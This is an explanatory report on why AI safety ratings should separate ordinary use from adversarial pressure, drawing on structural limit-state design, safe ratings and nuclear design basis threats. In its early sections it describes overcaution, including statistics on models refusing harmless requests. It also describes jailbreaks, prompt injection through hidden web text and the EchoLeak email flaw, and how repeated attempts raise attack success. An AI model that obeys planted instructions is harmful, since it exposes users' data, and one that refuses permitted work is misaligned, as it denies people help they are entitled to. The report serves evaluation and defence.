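# Reporting AI safety separately for ordinary use and for adversarial pressure

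## What a safety rating measures, and why the level of attack matters

A large language model is a program that writes a reply to a request in ordinary language (the prompt). An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a browser or a mailbox, so that it can carry out a task over several steps. A safety rating is a published score or grade for how often a model or agent does something harmful, such as explaining how to commit a crime or forwarding private files to a stranger. Nobody can yet predict a model's behaviour by examining its inner workings, so testers determine the rating by experiment. They send the system a large set of prompts, judge the responses against a written standard and count the failures.

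MLCommons, a nonprofit association that maintains standard tests (benchmarks) for AI, runs one such rating. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes its first full version. The official test has 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each of twelve hazards, including violent crime, breaches of privacy and unqualified medical or legal advice. The system under test answers each prompt once, with no follow-up. A panel of other language models marks each answer as violating or not, and the share of violating answers determines which of five grades the system gets. Excellent requires 0.1% or less. The other four grades depend on how the system compares with a reference model. A system that gives violating answers about as often as the reference gets Good, and one that does so at least three times as often gets Poor.

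Developers, companies that build products on other people's models, and officials who write standards and policy all read such grades. Ghosh and colleagues intend the single top-level grade for non-technical people who must decide whether to release a system, buy it or permit its use. A hospital's purchasing officer, for example, will not read 12,000 prompts, so the grade will often be all that this person knows about the system's safety.

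The grade depends heavily on what kind of user the testers have in mind. AILuminate's prompt writers played two kinds, one who asks for something hazardous outright and one who knows a few simple tricks. Neither is an expert attacker, and Ghosh and colleagues warn that an expert who adapted to a specific model would get unsafe answers substantially more often. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, covers only deliberate attempts to get past a model's defences, and only for weapons and hacking. A good result on one of these tests is weak evidence of how a model would do on the other.

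### The vocabulary, by way of a crossword

As a harmless example for the definitions, suppose a newspaper runs a weekly crossword with a cash prize and provides a chatbot to go with it. The chatbot may give hints, but it must not reveal answers before the competition closes.

*Ordinary use* is use by people who are not trying to defeat the system's safeguards. One reader might ask the chatbot what an anagram is, and another might simply ask for the answer to 14 across. Both are ordinary users, although the chatbot should help the first and refuse the second. *Adversarial pressure* is deliberate effort, by a person or through planted content, to make the system do what its safeguards should prevent. The second reader would be applying adversarial pressure if they came back and falsely claimed to be the crossword editor to get the answer.

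A *safeguard* is a technical measure against harmful output or action. The newspaper might train the model to refuse, or add a filter that blocks any reply containing a solution word. UK AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, a guide from the British government's AI Security Institute, covers the measures developers use to stop people from eliciting harmful information or actions. UK AISI first asks developers to state the requirements their safeguards should satisfy. For the crossword, the requirement is that the model gives no answers before Friday noon. Without it, nobody could say whether a generous hint was a failure.

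A *jailbreak* is user input built to get past the safeguards, such as a request for a poem whose lines begin with the letters of 14 across. In *prompt injection*, someone hides instructions in material that the model reads. For example, the chatbot might consult a puzzle blog for a hint, and the blog's owner might have used white text on a white page to tell it to print the whole grid. The user may be innocent in such a case. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the terminology of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, call this form "indirect" prompt injection and use "prompt injection" alone in a broader sense.

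Injection matters more for agents than for chatbots, because an agent can act on the planted instruction. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Before it was patched, a specially written email could expose sensitive data without the recipient clicking on anything.

A *threat model* describes who is attacking, what access, skill, tools, time and money they have, and what they want to achieve. For the newspaper, the attacker might be a reader with a free account, no programming skill and one evening to spare, who wants the prize. A rival paper with a paid engineer would be a different threat model, and the same chatbot might withstand one attacker but not the other. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who can send a single prompt and see the response, but cannot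 inspect the model's internals or hidden instructions, or adjust the attack over a longer conversation.

The *attack success rate* is the share of attack attempts that produce the harmful result. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that published rates usually count the attacker's goals instead, and that researchers differ on how many attempts they allow for each goal. Suppose testers try to get ten crossword answers, with twenty attempts at each. If six of the 200 attempts succeed, spread over five of the answers, the success rate could correctly be reported as 3% per attempt or 50% per goal.

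*Over-refusal* means refusing a harmless request. For example, the chatbot might decline to explain how cryptic clues work because the question contains the word "answer".

### Three kinds of input

A tester has to deal with three kinds of input, two from ordinary use and one from adversarial pressure, and a failure looks different in each.

| Input | Condition | Crossword example | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
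| Harmless request | Ordinary use | "What is an anagram?" | The system refuses |
| Hazardous request from a naive user | Ordinary use | "What is 14 across?" | The system complies |
| Hostile input | Adversarial pressure | The poem, or the hidden text on the blog | The system complies, or obeys the planted instruction |

Safety tests also need harmless prompts, because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on hazardous and hostile ones while being of no use to anyone. Maple and colleagues call such a system "vacuously safe". *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions that share vocabulary with dangerous ones, such as where to buy a can of coke or how to kill a Python process (that is, stop a running program). Meta's Llama 2, with the standing instructions it originally shipped with, refused 38% of them outright and another 21.6% in part. That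 model is long out of date, but researchers still build tests of this kind. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) adds a set of 580 single prompts, safe and unsafe, and a companion set of longer conversations. Maple and colleagues also say that some developers may train a model to reject anything that looks like a jailbreak, even when the request inside is benign, which makes the model more resistant to attack but increases over-refusal.

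"Naive" in the middle row describes a person's technique, not their motive. AILuminate's naive users are malicious or vulnerable people who ask directly. They include someone in distress who asks about self-harm and a would-be burglar who doesn't know about jailbreaks.

The boundaries between these categories are blurred. AILuminate's more knowledgeable user may claim to be an AI safety researcher to get an answer, which is weak adversarial pressure under the definitions above, so AILuminate's grade includes a small amount of adversarial testing. Testers can also put prompts in the wrong category. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed 160 "harmful" prompts from a published jailbreak study and found a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten prompts on political activities, they judged that compliance would clearly break OpenAI's rules for only one. A high failure rate on prompts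 like these is very weak evidence about a model's safety.

Different professions have tended to focus on different rows. Vassilev and colleagues, writing for security specialists, exclude flaws that cause failures without an attacker.

### Why an average and a worst case differ

The crossword's readers will ask next week roughly what they asked this week. Statisticians would say that they draw their requests from a fairly stable distribution, and this is what makes sampling work: if the chatbot leaks an answer in 1% of last month's conversations, about 1% is a reasonable forecast for next month. Write q(x) for the share of ordinary requests that take the form x, and f(x) for the chance that the system fails on x. The average failure rate is then

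Σ q(x) · f(x),

the sum over all requests of how common each one is times how often it goes wrong.

An attacker has no reason to draw from q. He looks for an x with a high f(x), and the relevant quantity becomes

max f(x), over every x that the threat model lets him send.

No ordinary reader asks for a poem that spells out 14 across, so q is practically zero for that request and it adds almost nothing to the average. But it may be the only request an attacker needs. The harm also differs, because a 1% failure rate in ordinary conversations means one reader in a hundred sees an answer too early, while a single attacker who gets the grid and posts it online ends the competition.

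*Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop organised by Rajeev Alur, describes the same divide as one between probabilistic and worst-case guarantees. Probabilistic guarantees rest on assumptions about the distribution of inputs, which may not hold in practice, and they can miss rare events. Worst-case guarantees cover rare events, but the mathematical methods behind them scale badly to complex systems. So nobody computes the worst case for a large language model. Testers search for it instead, which is called red teaming, and the true worst case is at least as bad as the worst they find. If they find nothing, that shows only that these testers could not find a failure with the time and skill they had.

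Retrying makes the gap wider. Language models usually pick their words with some randomness, so a prompt that fails once may succeed on the next try. Let p be the chance that a single attempt works. The chance that it does not work is 1 − p, and the chance that k independent attempts all come to nothing is (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is under 10% with ten attempts, about 63% with 100, and 98% with 392. Chouldechova and colleagues use 392 because one published attack took that many responses per request. Its inventors reported a success rate of 89%, against 31% for a rival method that they allowed only one final response. Much of that difference may come from the number of tries.

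Lowering p only slightly hinders an attacker who can automate attempts. If a developer cuts p tenfold, to 0.1%, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts again has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A script can make those attempts at almost no cost.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, and real attacks can depart from that assumption in either direction. Suppose a model always fails on one prompt in a hundred and never on the other ninety-nine. The average failure rate is 1%, and repeating every prompt a hundred times still produces failures on only 1% of them. In the formula, p must be the chance of success for the particular request the attacker repeats, which an average over many requests can hide. In an experiment on two Llama 2 models, Chouldechova and colleagues found that the single-try success rate stayed near 20% across most settings, while the chance of at least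 one success in 49 tries rose as they made the model's word choice more random. The extra randomness gave many prompts that previously had no chance of working a small one.

Attackers also learn from their failures, which pushes the true figure above the formula's. In a preliminary study that Ghosh and colleagues report, the company PRISM Eval used automatic optimisation to raise the effectiveness of its prompts from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. However, a company can keep k small by closing an account after its tenth suspicious message, at least if the attacker cannot easily open another. The formula is best used as a rough guide to how quickly a small p stops being reassuring as k grows.

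### Two models with the same score

In a hypothetical example, testers send each of two models 1,000 hazardous requests, 900 in plain words and 100 using a jailbreak. They then report a single average across both conditions.

| | Failures on 900 plain requests | Failures on 100 jailbreaks | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 45 (5%) | 5 (5%) | 5% |
| Model B | 9 (1%) | 41 (41%) | 5% |

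The combined score ranks Model A and Model B equal. Model B is safer when people ask plainly, but it fails against two in five jailbreaks. A school that wants a homework helper for a supervised classroom might reasonably choose B. A bank that offers an assistant to anonymous strangers should not, but it couldn't tell that from the combined score. Model A is also vulnerable. If its 5% failure rate held for every request and the attempts were independent, an attacker with ten tries would succeed at least once about 40% of the time.

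The two models also tie only because of the share of jailbreaks in the test. If one prompt in every hundred had been a jailbreak, B would have failed on 1.4% of prompts. If half had been jailbreaks, B would have failed on 21%. A would have failed on 5% in both cases, so the testers' choice of proportions determines which model looks safer.

Maple and colleagues therefore treat safety on plain requests and resistance to jailbreaks as related but separate properties. Structural engineers similarly check a building once for everyday use and once for collapse. For AI systems, it is less settled what a rating should report for each condition and against which attacker.

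## Structural design codes: separate checks for use and for collapse

Structural engineers check separately whether a design will stay usable and whether it will collapse. A floor, for example, could sag and crack the ceiling below it, or break and kill the people standing on it. The two calculations use different loads and very different tolerances for failure. This method is called limit state design, where a limit state is a condition beyond which a structure no longer meets a stated requirement. Engineers have used it for some seventy years and have had to settle questions that also arise for AI ratings, such as which load to assume and how much safer a concert hall should be than a barn.

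### From one safety factor to several

Until the middle of the twentieth century, engineers mostly used the permissible-stress method. They calculated the stress in each part of a structure (the force on each square millimetre of material) under the loads they expected in service. They kept it below a permissible value, which was the stress at which the material gives way divided by a single safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, a steel that yields, or starts to deform permanently, at 355 newtons per square millimetre would have a permissible stress of 237.

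The permissible-stress method uses a single factor to cover every uncertainty. An engineer can calculate the weight of a concrete slab quite closely but is much less sure how many people will crowd onto it for a party, yet the method gives both loads the same margin.

A permissible-stress check may give no margin when two loads oppose each other. Suppose a canopy weighs 10 kilonewtons (kN), about as much as a small car, and the expected wind lifts it with a force of 8 kN. The weight exceeds the uplift, so the bolts that hold the canopy down carry no load. Their calculated stress is zero, which is below any permissible value. Yet a wind force 30% higher than expected would lift the canopy off.

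Limit state design grew out of research that N. S. Streletski led in the Soviet Union, which wrote the method into its building regulations in 1955. Hungary had already put an early version into its national rules in December 1950. According to NIST, the US standards institute, the change began in the United States, Canada and Western Europe in the late 1960s. Engineers there wanted a more rational way to keep buildings safe under rare, dangerous conditions and working from day to day.

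American steel designers can still choose between the two methods. Their code writers set the methods to give the same result when the changeable load is three times the permanent load. At other ratios, the older method gives structures that are either less reliable or less economical.

European engineers use the Eurocodes, a set of common standards for structural design. One of them, EN 1990, sets out the principles behind the others, and BSI's *Eurocode — Basis of structural design* (2002) is the British edition of its first version. A second generation is now replacing it. Formichi (2025), who chairs the committee in charge, presents the changes in *EN 1990 ‘Eurocode’*. The new edition covers foundations and other geotechnical structures more fully, has a separate part for existing buildings and makes robustness an explicit requirement, but the main safety factors stay the same. The two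 generations currently overlap. In the United Kingdom, the older documents still apply until 30 March 2028 unless an authority or a project's specification provides otherwise, according to BSI's *Eurocode 1 — Actions on structures* (2025).

### Loads, factors and combinations

EN 1990 requires designers to distinguish between two kinds of limit state. *Ultimate limit states*, such as collapse and overturning, concern the safety of people or of the structure. *Serviceability limit states* concern normal functioning, comfort and appearance, and include sagging, cracking and vibration. Designers may skip one check only if they have enough information to prove that the other covers it.

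Both checks start from a *characteristic load*, the main reference value for a load. For a structure's own weight, which varies little, designers use the average. For wind and snow, they use the value with a 2% chance of being exceeded in any one year (a 50-year return period). The formula for repeated attacks, 1 − (1 − p)^k, also gives the chance of exceeding this value in at least one of 50 years, which is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. A building will therefore probably meet a load greater than its characteristic load at some point, so the designer has to add a margin.

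That margin is the *partial factor*, and the characteristic load multiplied by it is the *design load*. EN 1990 recommends factors of 1.35 for permanent loads and 1.5 for variable ones, though each country may set its own. A permanent load that helps the structure gets a smaller factor. For the canopy, the designer multiplies the weight by 0.9, giving 9 kN, and the wind by 1.5, giving 12 kN. The canopy now fails the check, so the designer has to anchor it.

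Designers apply a separate factor to strength. They usually start from a characteristic strength, which 95% of specimens would exceed, and divide it by a partial factor for the material.

A *load combination* is the set of loads that a designer assumes to act at the same time. Strong winds and crowded floors seldom peak together, so the designer takes one variable load at its full design value and reduces the others. Suppose a column in an office block carries 100 kN of permanent load, 80 kN from people and furniture, and 30 kN from wind. With the floor load leading, the total is

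1.35 × 100 + 1.5 × 80 + 1.5 × 0.6 × 30 = 282 kN.

When wind is the leading load, the designer reduces the floor load instead, multiplying it by 0.7, and the total is 264 kN. The designer has to allow for the larger total.

The check against collapse is then

E_d ≤ R_d,

where E_d is the design effect (what the combined design loads do to the structure, for instance how strongly they bend it) and R_d is the design resistance, the most that the structure can take after the reduction for uncertain strength. The check for use is

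E_d ≤ C_d,

where C_d is a limit on something like sag. The partial factors in this second check are normally 1.0, because the designer wants to know how the floor will behave under realistic loads.

The designer and client agree on the serviceability limits for each project, while national authorities set the safety factors against collapse. A client may accept a springy floor to save money, but cannot reduce the safety factors, which also protect everyone else in the building.

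### One beam through both checks

As an example, a steel beam spans 6 m and rests on a support at each end. It carries a permanent load of 10 kN/m, including its own weight, and an imposed load of 8 kN/m from people and furniture. The beam is an IPE 240, a standard I-shaped section 240 mm deep, in S355 steel, which yields at 355 N/mm². The floor slab prevents it from buckling sideways, which could otherwise make it fail at a lower load.

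For strength, the design load is 1.35 × 10 + 1.5 × 8 = 25.5 kN/m. An evenly loaded beam bends most at the middle, where the bending moment (the turning effect of the loads) is

wL²/8 = 25.5 × 6²/8 ≈ 115 kNm.

The section's plastic modulus, which measures how much its shape contributes to bending strength, is about 367 cm³. Multiplying this by the yield stress, with a material factor of 1.0, gives a resistance of about 130 kNm, and the beam passes with 12% to spare.

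For use, the load is the unfactored 10 + 8 = 18 kN/m. The sag at the middle is

5wL⁴/(384EI),

where E is the stiffness of steel, 210,000 N/mm², and I is the second moment of area, which measures how much the section's shape resists bending out of line. For an IPE 240, I is 3,892 cm⁴. The sag comes to about 37 mm. A common limit is the span divided by 250, or 24 mm, so the beam fails.

| | Strength | Sag |
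|---|---|---|
| Load | 25.5 kN/m | 18 kN/m |
| Calculated effect | 115 kNm | 37 mm |
| Limit | 130 kNm | 24 mm |
| Share of limit used | 88% | 155% |

The load used to calculate sag depends on what the client wants to protect. The full 18 kN/m is appropriate where sagging would do permanent damage, such as cracking a partition wall. If only the floor's appearance matters, EN 1990 allows the designer to count only the part of the imposed load that is present much of the time, which is 30% for an office. This reduces the calculated sag to about 26 mm, which is still slightly too much. A fabricator could also bend the beam upwards by 15 mm beforehand, so that it ends up 22 mm below level under full load.

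Making the same section from S460, a stronger grade of steel, would raise its resistance to 169 kNm, but it would still sag 37 mm because the two grades are equally stiff. The designer needs a deeper section. An IPE 270 exceeds the sag limit by a millimetre, while an IPE 300 sags 17 mm and passes. The IPE 300 uses only about half of its strength, so the check for everyday use determines the size of the beam on this floor.

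On a short, heavily loaded span, the results can be reversed. If the original IPE 240 spans only 3 m but carries 40 kN/m of permanent load and 45 kN/m of imposed load, it sags 11 mm, within the 12 mm limit, but the design moment is 137 kNm and the beam can resist only 130 kNm. It resembles the hypothetical Model B, which was safe on plain requests but weak against jailbreaks. An engineer who knew only that the beam had passed the sag check could not tell that it was too weak. Averaging the two percentages would not help either, because spare strength does not reduce sag.

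### How much failure each check tolerates

No safety factor can rule out failure, because loads and strengths both vary. Code writers measure the remaining risk with the *reliability index*, β. If R is a beam's resistance and E is the effect of the loads on it, the beam fails when the margin R − E is zero or less. β is the mean of this margin divided by its standard deviation.

Suppose beams of a certain type can resist 150 units on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and the greatest load effect each one meets in 50 years averages 90, with a standard deviation of 12. If the two vary independently, the average margin is 60 and its standard deviation is √(10² + 12²), or 15.6. So β is about 3.8. If the margin follows a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve), the probability of failure is

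P_f = Φ(−β),

where Φ(−β) is the share of the curve that lies more than β standard deviations below the average.

For an ordinary building, EN 1990:2002 sets a target reliability index of 3.8 over 50 years for ultimate limit states, such as collapse, which means a failure probability of about 1 in 14,000. For irreversible serviceability failures, such as permanent cracks, the target is 1.5, or about 1 in 15. The accepted probability of such serviceability failures is therefore about 900 times that of collapse. Formichi confirms that 3.8 remains the central value in the second generation of the code, and that national authorities make the final choice.

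Code writers can work back from the target to the partial factors by first dividing the safety margin between load and strength. With β at 3.8, the usual division gives the design load effect about a 1 in 260 chance of being exceeded, and sets the design resistance so that about 1 beam in 850 would fall below it. For a permanent load that follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10% of its average, the design value is 1 + 0.7 × 3.8 × 0.10, or 1.27 times the average. Allowing a further 5% to 15% for errors in the engineer's model raises this to between 1.33 and 1.46. The recommended factor of 1.35 is within that range.

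But according to BSI's text of the 2002 code, the drafters mainly calibrated the factors to long experience of building, and did not derive most of them in this way. The new edition kept 1.35 and 1.5 for similar reasons, although a purely mathematical optimisation gave 1.2 for permanent loads, 1.6 for imposed loads, 1.94 for wind and 2.35 for snow. With the optimised factors, the design moment for the 6 m beam would change little if the 8 kN/m came from people and furniture. If the load came from snow, the design moment would rise to 139 kNm and the beam would fail the check for collapse.

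In *Reliability background of the Eurocodes*, quoted by Formichi, Vrouwenvelder, Dimova and colleagues advise caution about such a jump. They say that the theoretical basis is open to question, that no poor track record makes a change urgent, and that a change could have economic consequences. Their position is reasonable for people with a track record to consult. It also implies that 3.8 is an average across many kinds of structure, and that a roof that mainly carries snow may fall below it.

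Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) calculated the index for various structural members under the factors each country had chosen, and the results ranged from 2.9 for a composite floor slab in Latvia to 6.8 for a masonry wall in the United Kingdom. Those values correspond to failure probabilities of about 1 in 540 and 1 in 190 billion. The second figure is hard to take literally. The 2002 code itself describes the probabilities as notional, useful for comparing designs and calibrating codes but not for predicting how many buildings will collapse. Real failures depend heavily on human error, which the partial factors don't account for.

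### Consequence classes, rare events and accidents

A concert hall needs a larger margin against collapse than a barn. EN 1990:2002 defines three consequence classes, based on the loss of life, financial loss and environmental damage a failure would cause.

| Class | Examples | Target β over 50 years | Approximate failure probability | Multiplier on load factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC1 | Greenhouses, storage barns | 3.3 | 1 in 2,000 | 0.9 |
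| CC2 | Homes, offices | 3.8 | 1 in 14,000 | 1.0 |
| CC3 | Grandstands, concert halls | 4.3 | 1 in 120,000 | 1.1 |

In a concert hall, the 6 m beam would have to resist 126 kNm instead of 115, and would still just pass. For this class, however, the drafters generally preferred other measures, mainly independent checking, to larger factors. The designer of a barn may check their own calculations, but for a grandstand the recommended minimum is a check by a different organisation. The partial factors make no allowance for gross mistakes, so an independent check may add more safety than another 10% of steel.

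The second generation adds a lowest class, CC0, and a highest class, CC4. For CC0 structures, designers may use other rules instead of the Eurocodes. How a structure fails matters as well as the consequences. *Target Reliability*, guidance from the Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), recommends a higher reliability target for a part that would collapse suddenly than for one that gives warning, because a warning leaves time to get people out.

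Earthquake engineers use more than two checks. JRC's *The second generation Eurocodes* (2025) lists three levels of shaking for an ordinary building, each matched to the most damage the building may suffer. Under an earthquake with a return period of 60 years, damage should stay limited. Under a 475-year earthquake, which has a 10% chance of being exceeded in 50 years, the building may be significantly damaged but should still carry its vertical loads. Engineers use the 1,600-year earthquake to check for near collapse, or the 5,000-year earthquake for the most important class of building. An owner can therefore learn how a building should perform as the shaking gets worse, which a single pass mark would not show.

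EN 1990 classes explosions and collisions as accidental loads and treats them differently, because most buildings never experience one. The designer specifies a value for the event and sets the partial factors on the loads to 1.0, since the accident is already an extreme assumption. The designer also reduces the everyday loads, because an explosion is unlikely to coincide with a full floor. For an office beam like the one above, the designer might combine the blast with 10 + 0.5 × 8 = 14 kN/m.

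Nobody can list every possible accident, so EN 1990 also requires robustness, meaning that an adverse event should not cause disproportionate damage. Formichi illustrates this with Ronan Point, a London tower block where a gas explosion in one flat in 1968 brought down a corner of the building. Designers can tie the parts of a structure together, or arrange them so that the building survives the loss of one column.

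This idea carries over to AI quite easily because it assumes that some part will fail. The newspaper with the crossword chatbot could give the model only the answer to the clue under discussion. A successful jailbreak would then reveal one word instead of the whole grid.

### Where the analogy fails

Limit states classify failures by consequence, while a rating that separates ordinary use from adversarial pressure classifies them by cause, so the categories do not correspond. If a balcony collapses because too many guests crowd onto it, it has reached an ultimate limit state, although nobody attacked it. Similarly, an AI system can cause serious harm in ordinary use and only trivial harm under attack.

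| | Minor harm | Serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | A chatbot won't explain what an anagram is | A chatbot gives a patient a dangerous dose in answer to a plain question |
| Adversarial pressure | A prankster tricks a chatbot into writing a rude limerick | An attacker obtains usable instructions for a weapon |

An engineer applying limit states literally would put both examples in the right-hand column under the stricter check. So a developer who treats ordinary use as the "serviceability" half of a rating, and accepts a failure rate of 1 in 15 there, has misread the structural codes, because the dangerous dose belongs with collapse. A rating that divides its results by whether an attacker is present also needs to record how severe the failures are in each half.

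The loads in a structural code also don't depend on the design. A meteorologist can estimate the 50-year snow load for a town without knowing anything about its roofs. Suppose one rafter in a hundred has a hidden flaw that makes it 30% weaker than the rest. Snow falls on the roof regardless of the flaw, which may never matter if there is no very heavy snowfall. But a saboteur who wanted the roof down would look for that rafter and put a jack under it. If the owner reinforced it, the saboteur would look for the next weakest.

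The standard calculation of β treats E as independent of R, but an attacker studies R before choosing E. The bell curve for E then no longer describes the loads the structure will face, so a β calculated from it is not a reliable guide to the risk.

Return periods have the same problem. Records of past snowfall give some idea of the heaviest fall in 50 years, but jailbreaks have no equivalent return period. Someone may find a new method next week and publish it, making it available to thousands of people with no skill of their own. Every copy of a given model also shares the same weakness, whereas two buildings designed to the same code contain different pieces of steel, and a storm that destroys one may leave the other standing.

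Structural engineers also have the advantage of a common scale. A beam that can carry 25.5 kN/m without breaking can also carry 18 kN/m in the same arrangement, so one heavy load covers all the lighter ones. Attacks on a language model have no such scale. A model that resists an expert's automated search may still fail on a clumsy request in an unusual language, so passing the harder test does not prove that it would pass the easier one. Testers therefore have to say which attacks they tried, whereas an engineer can give a load in kilonewtons per metre. The lack of a scale, and of a long record to calibrate against, is also a reason to be wary of using partial factors in AI ratings.

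The Eurocodes largely do not cover deliberate attacks. EN 1991-1-7 is the part on accidental loads, and its first edition, *Eurocode 1* (2006) from the European standards committee CEN, does not specifically deal with external explosions, warfare or terrorism. The scope of the 2025 edition no longer mentions war or terrorism, but BSI's text of it excludes high explosives that detonate, which rules out most bombs. The rules mainly cover collisions with vehicles, trains, ships and helicopters, and gas or dust explosions inside a building. A designer can use them to protect a column from a lorry that skids off the road, but they are a poor guide to protecting it from a driver who has chosen the column in advance and loaded the lorry to damage it.

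EN 1990:2002 notes that special structures, such as nuclear installations, may need further provisions. The people who protect those sites do plan for an intelligent opponent, which they specify in a written "design basis threat".

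## Safes, nuclear sites and certified software: ratings that name the attacker

The people who rate safes, protect nuclear plants and certify security products first describe an attacker, then test the product or site against that attacker.

### Safes: minutes and tools

American manufacturers submit burglary-resistant safes for testing under UL 687, a standard that originated with the testing organisation Underwriters Laboratories (UL). The class on a safe's label combines a code for the tools with a number of minutes. TL stands for tools, TRTL adds cutting torches, and TXTL adds explosives as well. The suffix X6 means that testers attack all six sides. ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2011) lists ten classes, including these five:

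| Class | Attackers' tools | Minutes | Where testers attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL-15 | Common hand tools, including electric ones | 15 | Door and front face |
| TL-30 | The same, plus abrasive cutting wheels and power saws | 30 | Door and front face |
| TRTL-30 | Tools and cutting torches | 30 | Door and front face |
| TRTL-60X6 | Tools and cutting torches | 60 | Door and body |
| TXTL-60X6 | Tools, cutting torches and explosives | 60 | Door and body |

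A safe earns the TL-30 label if testers can neither open its door nor cut a six-square-inch hole (slightly smaller than a credit card) through it in 30 minutes of *net working time*. The testers work in pairs, according to *UL Rated Safes*, a guide from the manufacturer American Security Safes. The dealer Safe and Vault Store says they have the blueprints and can take the safe apart beforehand to see how it works.

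Net working time counts only the time a tool is on the safe. If two burglars drill for two minutes at a time and pause for three minutes between turns to change bits or listen for footsteps, 30 minutes of net working time will take them 72 minutes.

Home gun safes come under another standard, UL 1037. UL Solutions' *Anti-theft Device Testing and Certification* describes three levels of the standard, which differ in both the attacker and what counts as a break-in. At the lowest, one technician has five minutes with common hand tools. At the next, two technicians have ten minutes to make a six-square-inch opening with carbide drills and pressure devices. At the highest, they use the most advanced tools, and the safe fails if they make an opening larger than two square inches.

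A shopkeeper can compare the minutes on a safe's label with how long the police take to respond to an alarm. If the police arrive within 20 minutes, a TL-30 safe leaves some margin, at least against burglars with no better tools than the testers had.

In *Safecracking for the computer scientist*, Blaze (2004) explains that the rated minutes are neither a reliable minimum nor a good maximum for how long a break-in takes. Someone may invent a tool that works faster, and burglars may take longer because few work under laboratory conditions with the best equipment. The US government's purchasing agency rates some containers at zero minutes against forced entry, yet Blaze says opening one in the field may take an hour or longer.

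A safe can also have a strong door but a much weaker lock. According to Security Safe Store's *Burglary Rating Classification*, a TL-15 safe may have a Group 2 combination lock. Blaze explains that a Group 1 lock should withstand expert manipulation (working out the combination from small signs in the dial's behaviour) for at least 20 hours, while a Group 2 lock offers only "moderate" resistance. A practised person could therefore open a heavy safe without leaving a mark, and the buyer could not have predicted this from the minutes on the label.

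UL also requires a Group 2 lock to have a million combinations. But the dial tolerates small errors, so many of these are interchangeable, and the mechanism rules out some final numbers. Blaze calculates that the loosest lock the standard permits has about 51,200 distinct combinations. Customers who follow one manufacturer's advice on choosing a good combination would have only 22,330 options. A robotic dialler can search the combinations of most such locks overnight or over a weekend.

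A safe rating based on drills and saws does not show how well the safe resists attacks on its electronic lock, some of which are very inexpensive. Schneier (2016) reported in *Hacking Electronic Safes* that a hacker called Plore had recovered the codes of locks that UL designated Type 1 High Security. Plore measured how much power one lock used and how long another took to perform its operations. In 2025, James Rowley and Mark Omo revealed two ways to open Securam ProLogic locks. One misuses a feature intended for locksmiths and needs no special hardware, according to Omo (quoted in Schneier, 2025, *Hacking Electronic Safes*). WIRED reported that eight popular brands of safe used the lock and that its maker had no plans to update the lock's software.

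Standards bodies have responded to some new attacks by adding them to the tests. UL introduced Group 2M for locks that resist an expert for up to two hours, and Group 1R for locks that also resist radiological analysis. According to the manufacturer Chubbsafes, the T2 certification reflects an update of the standard for safes to include advanced tools. However, a new test does not strengthen a safe that a shop bought ten years ago.

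### Nuclear sites: one official attacker

Safes are rated in graded classes, but the owner of a nuclear plant must be able to repel attacks up to a single official level, the *design basis threat*. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American plants, defines it as a general description of adversaries who might try to steal nuclear material or commit sabotage that releases radiation. Owners must defend against these adversaries "with high assurance".

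The public version, in section 73.1 of the NRC's regulations, describes well-trained attackers who are willing to kill or die, may have an accomplice on the staff, and carry automatic weapons and explosives. It also covers vehicle bombs and cyber attacks, but does not give the number of attackers or the size of the bombs. The NRC keeps such details in restricted documents because a real group could otherwise bring more attackers than the guards had prepared for. But this secrecy also prevents people who live near a plant from judging whether the assumed attacker is realistic.

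The NRC sets the threat and revises it from time to time. It revised the threat by order in April 2003, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Congress later gave the NRC twelve factors to consider, and in 2007 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Design Basis Threat* turned similar requirements into a general rule. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (2012), the revised threat included attackers who could form several teams and use several entry points.

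The 2007 rule left out a deliberate airliner crash, which the NRC regarded as a matter for airport security and the armed forces. But in 2009 the NRC required designers of new reactors to assess the effects of such a crash.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has run mock attacks to test the guards since 1991, according to its *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections*. A 2005 law requires one at each plant at least every three years. A team playing the attackers tries to get in and simulate damage to vital equipment, while the guards try to stop them. This resembles red teaming more than a structural calculation, because the result depends on the attacking team's skill. The guards also know in advance that an exercise is coming, partly to prevent accidental shootings.

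A plant's protection also depends on what its guards have to prevent. In June 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed less prescriptive security rules, which it said would still provide reasonable assurance of safety. Its *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) estimates that the whole package, which also covers drug testing and other matters, would save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate.

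The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) argues that guards would no longer have to prevent some attacks that could release more radiation than the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, and that owners could rely on local police instead of their own armed force. The group's spokesman has long campaigned for stronger security at nuclear plants, and the NRC presents the proposal very differently. But if the group's reading is right, a plant could meet the rules with much weaker protection even if the attacker specified in them stayed the same.

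### Certified products: points for the easiest attack

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as smartcards and operating systems. Evaluators play an attacker of a stated strength, or *attack potential*, which may be Basic, Enhanced-Basic, Moderate or High. Following the evaluators' manual, *CEM:2022* (2022), they score the effort an attack requires by adding up points for five factors.

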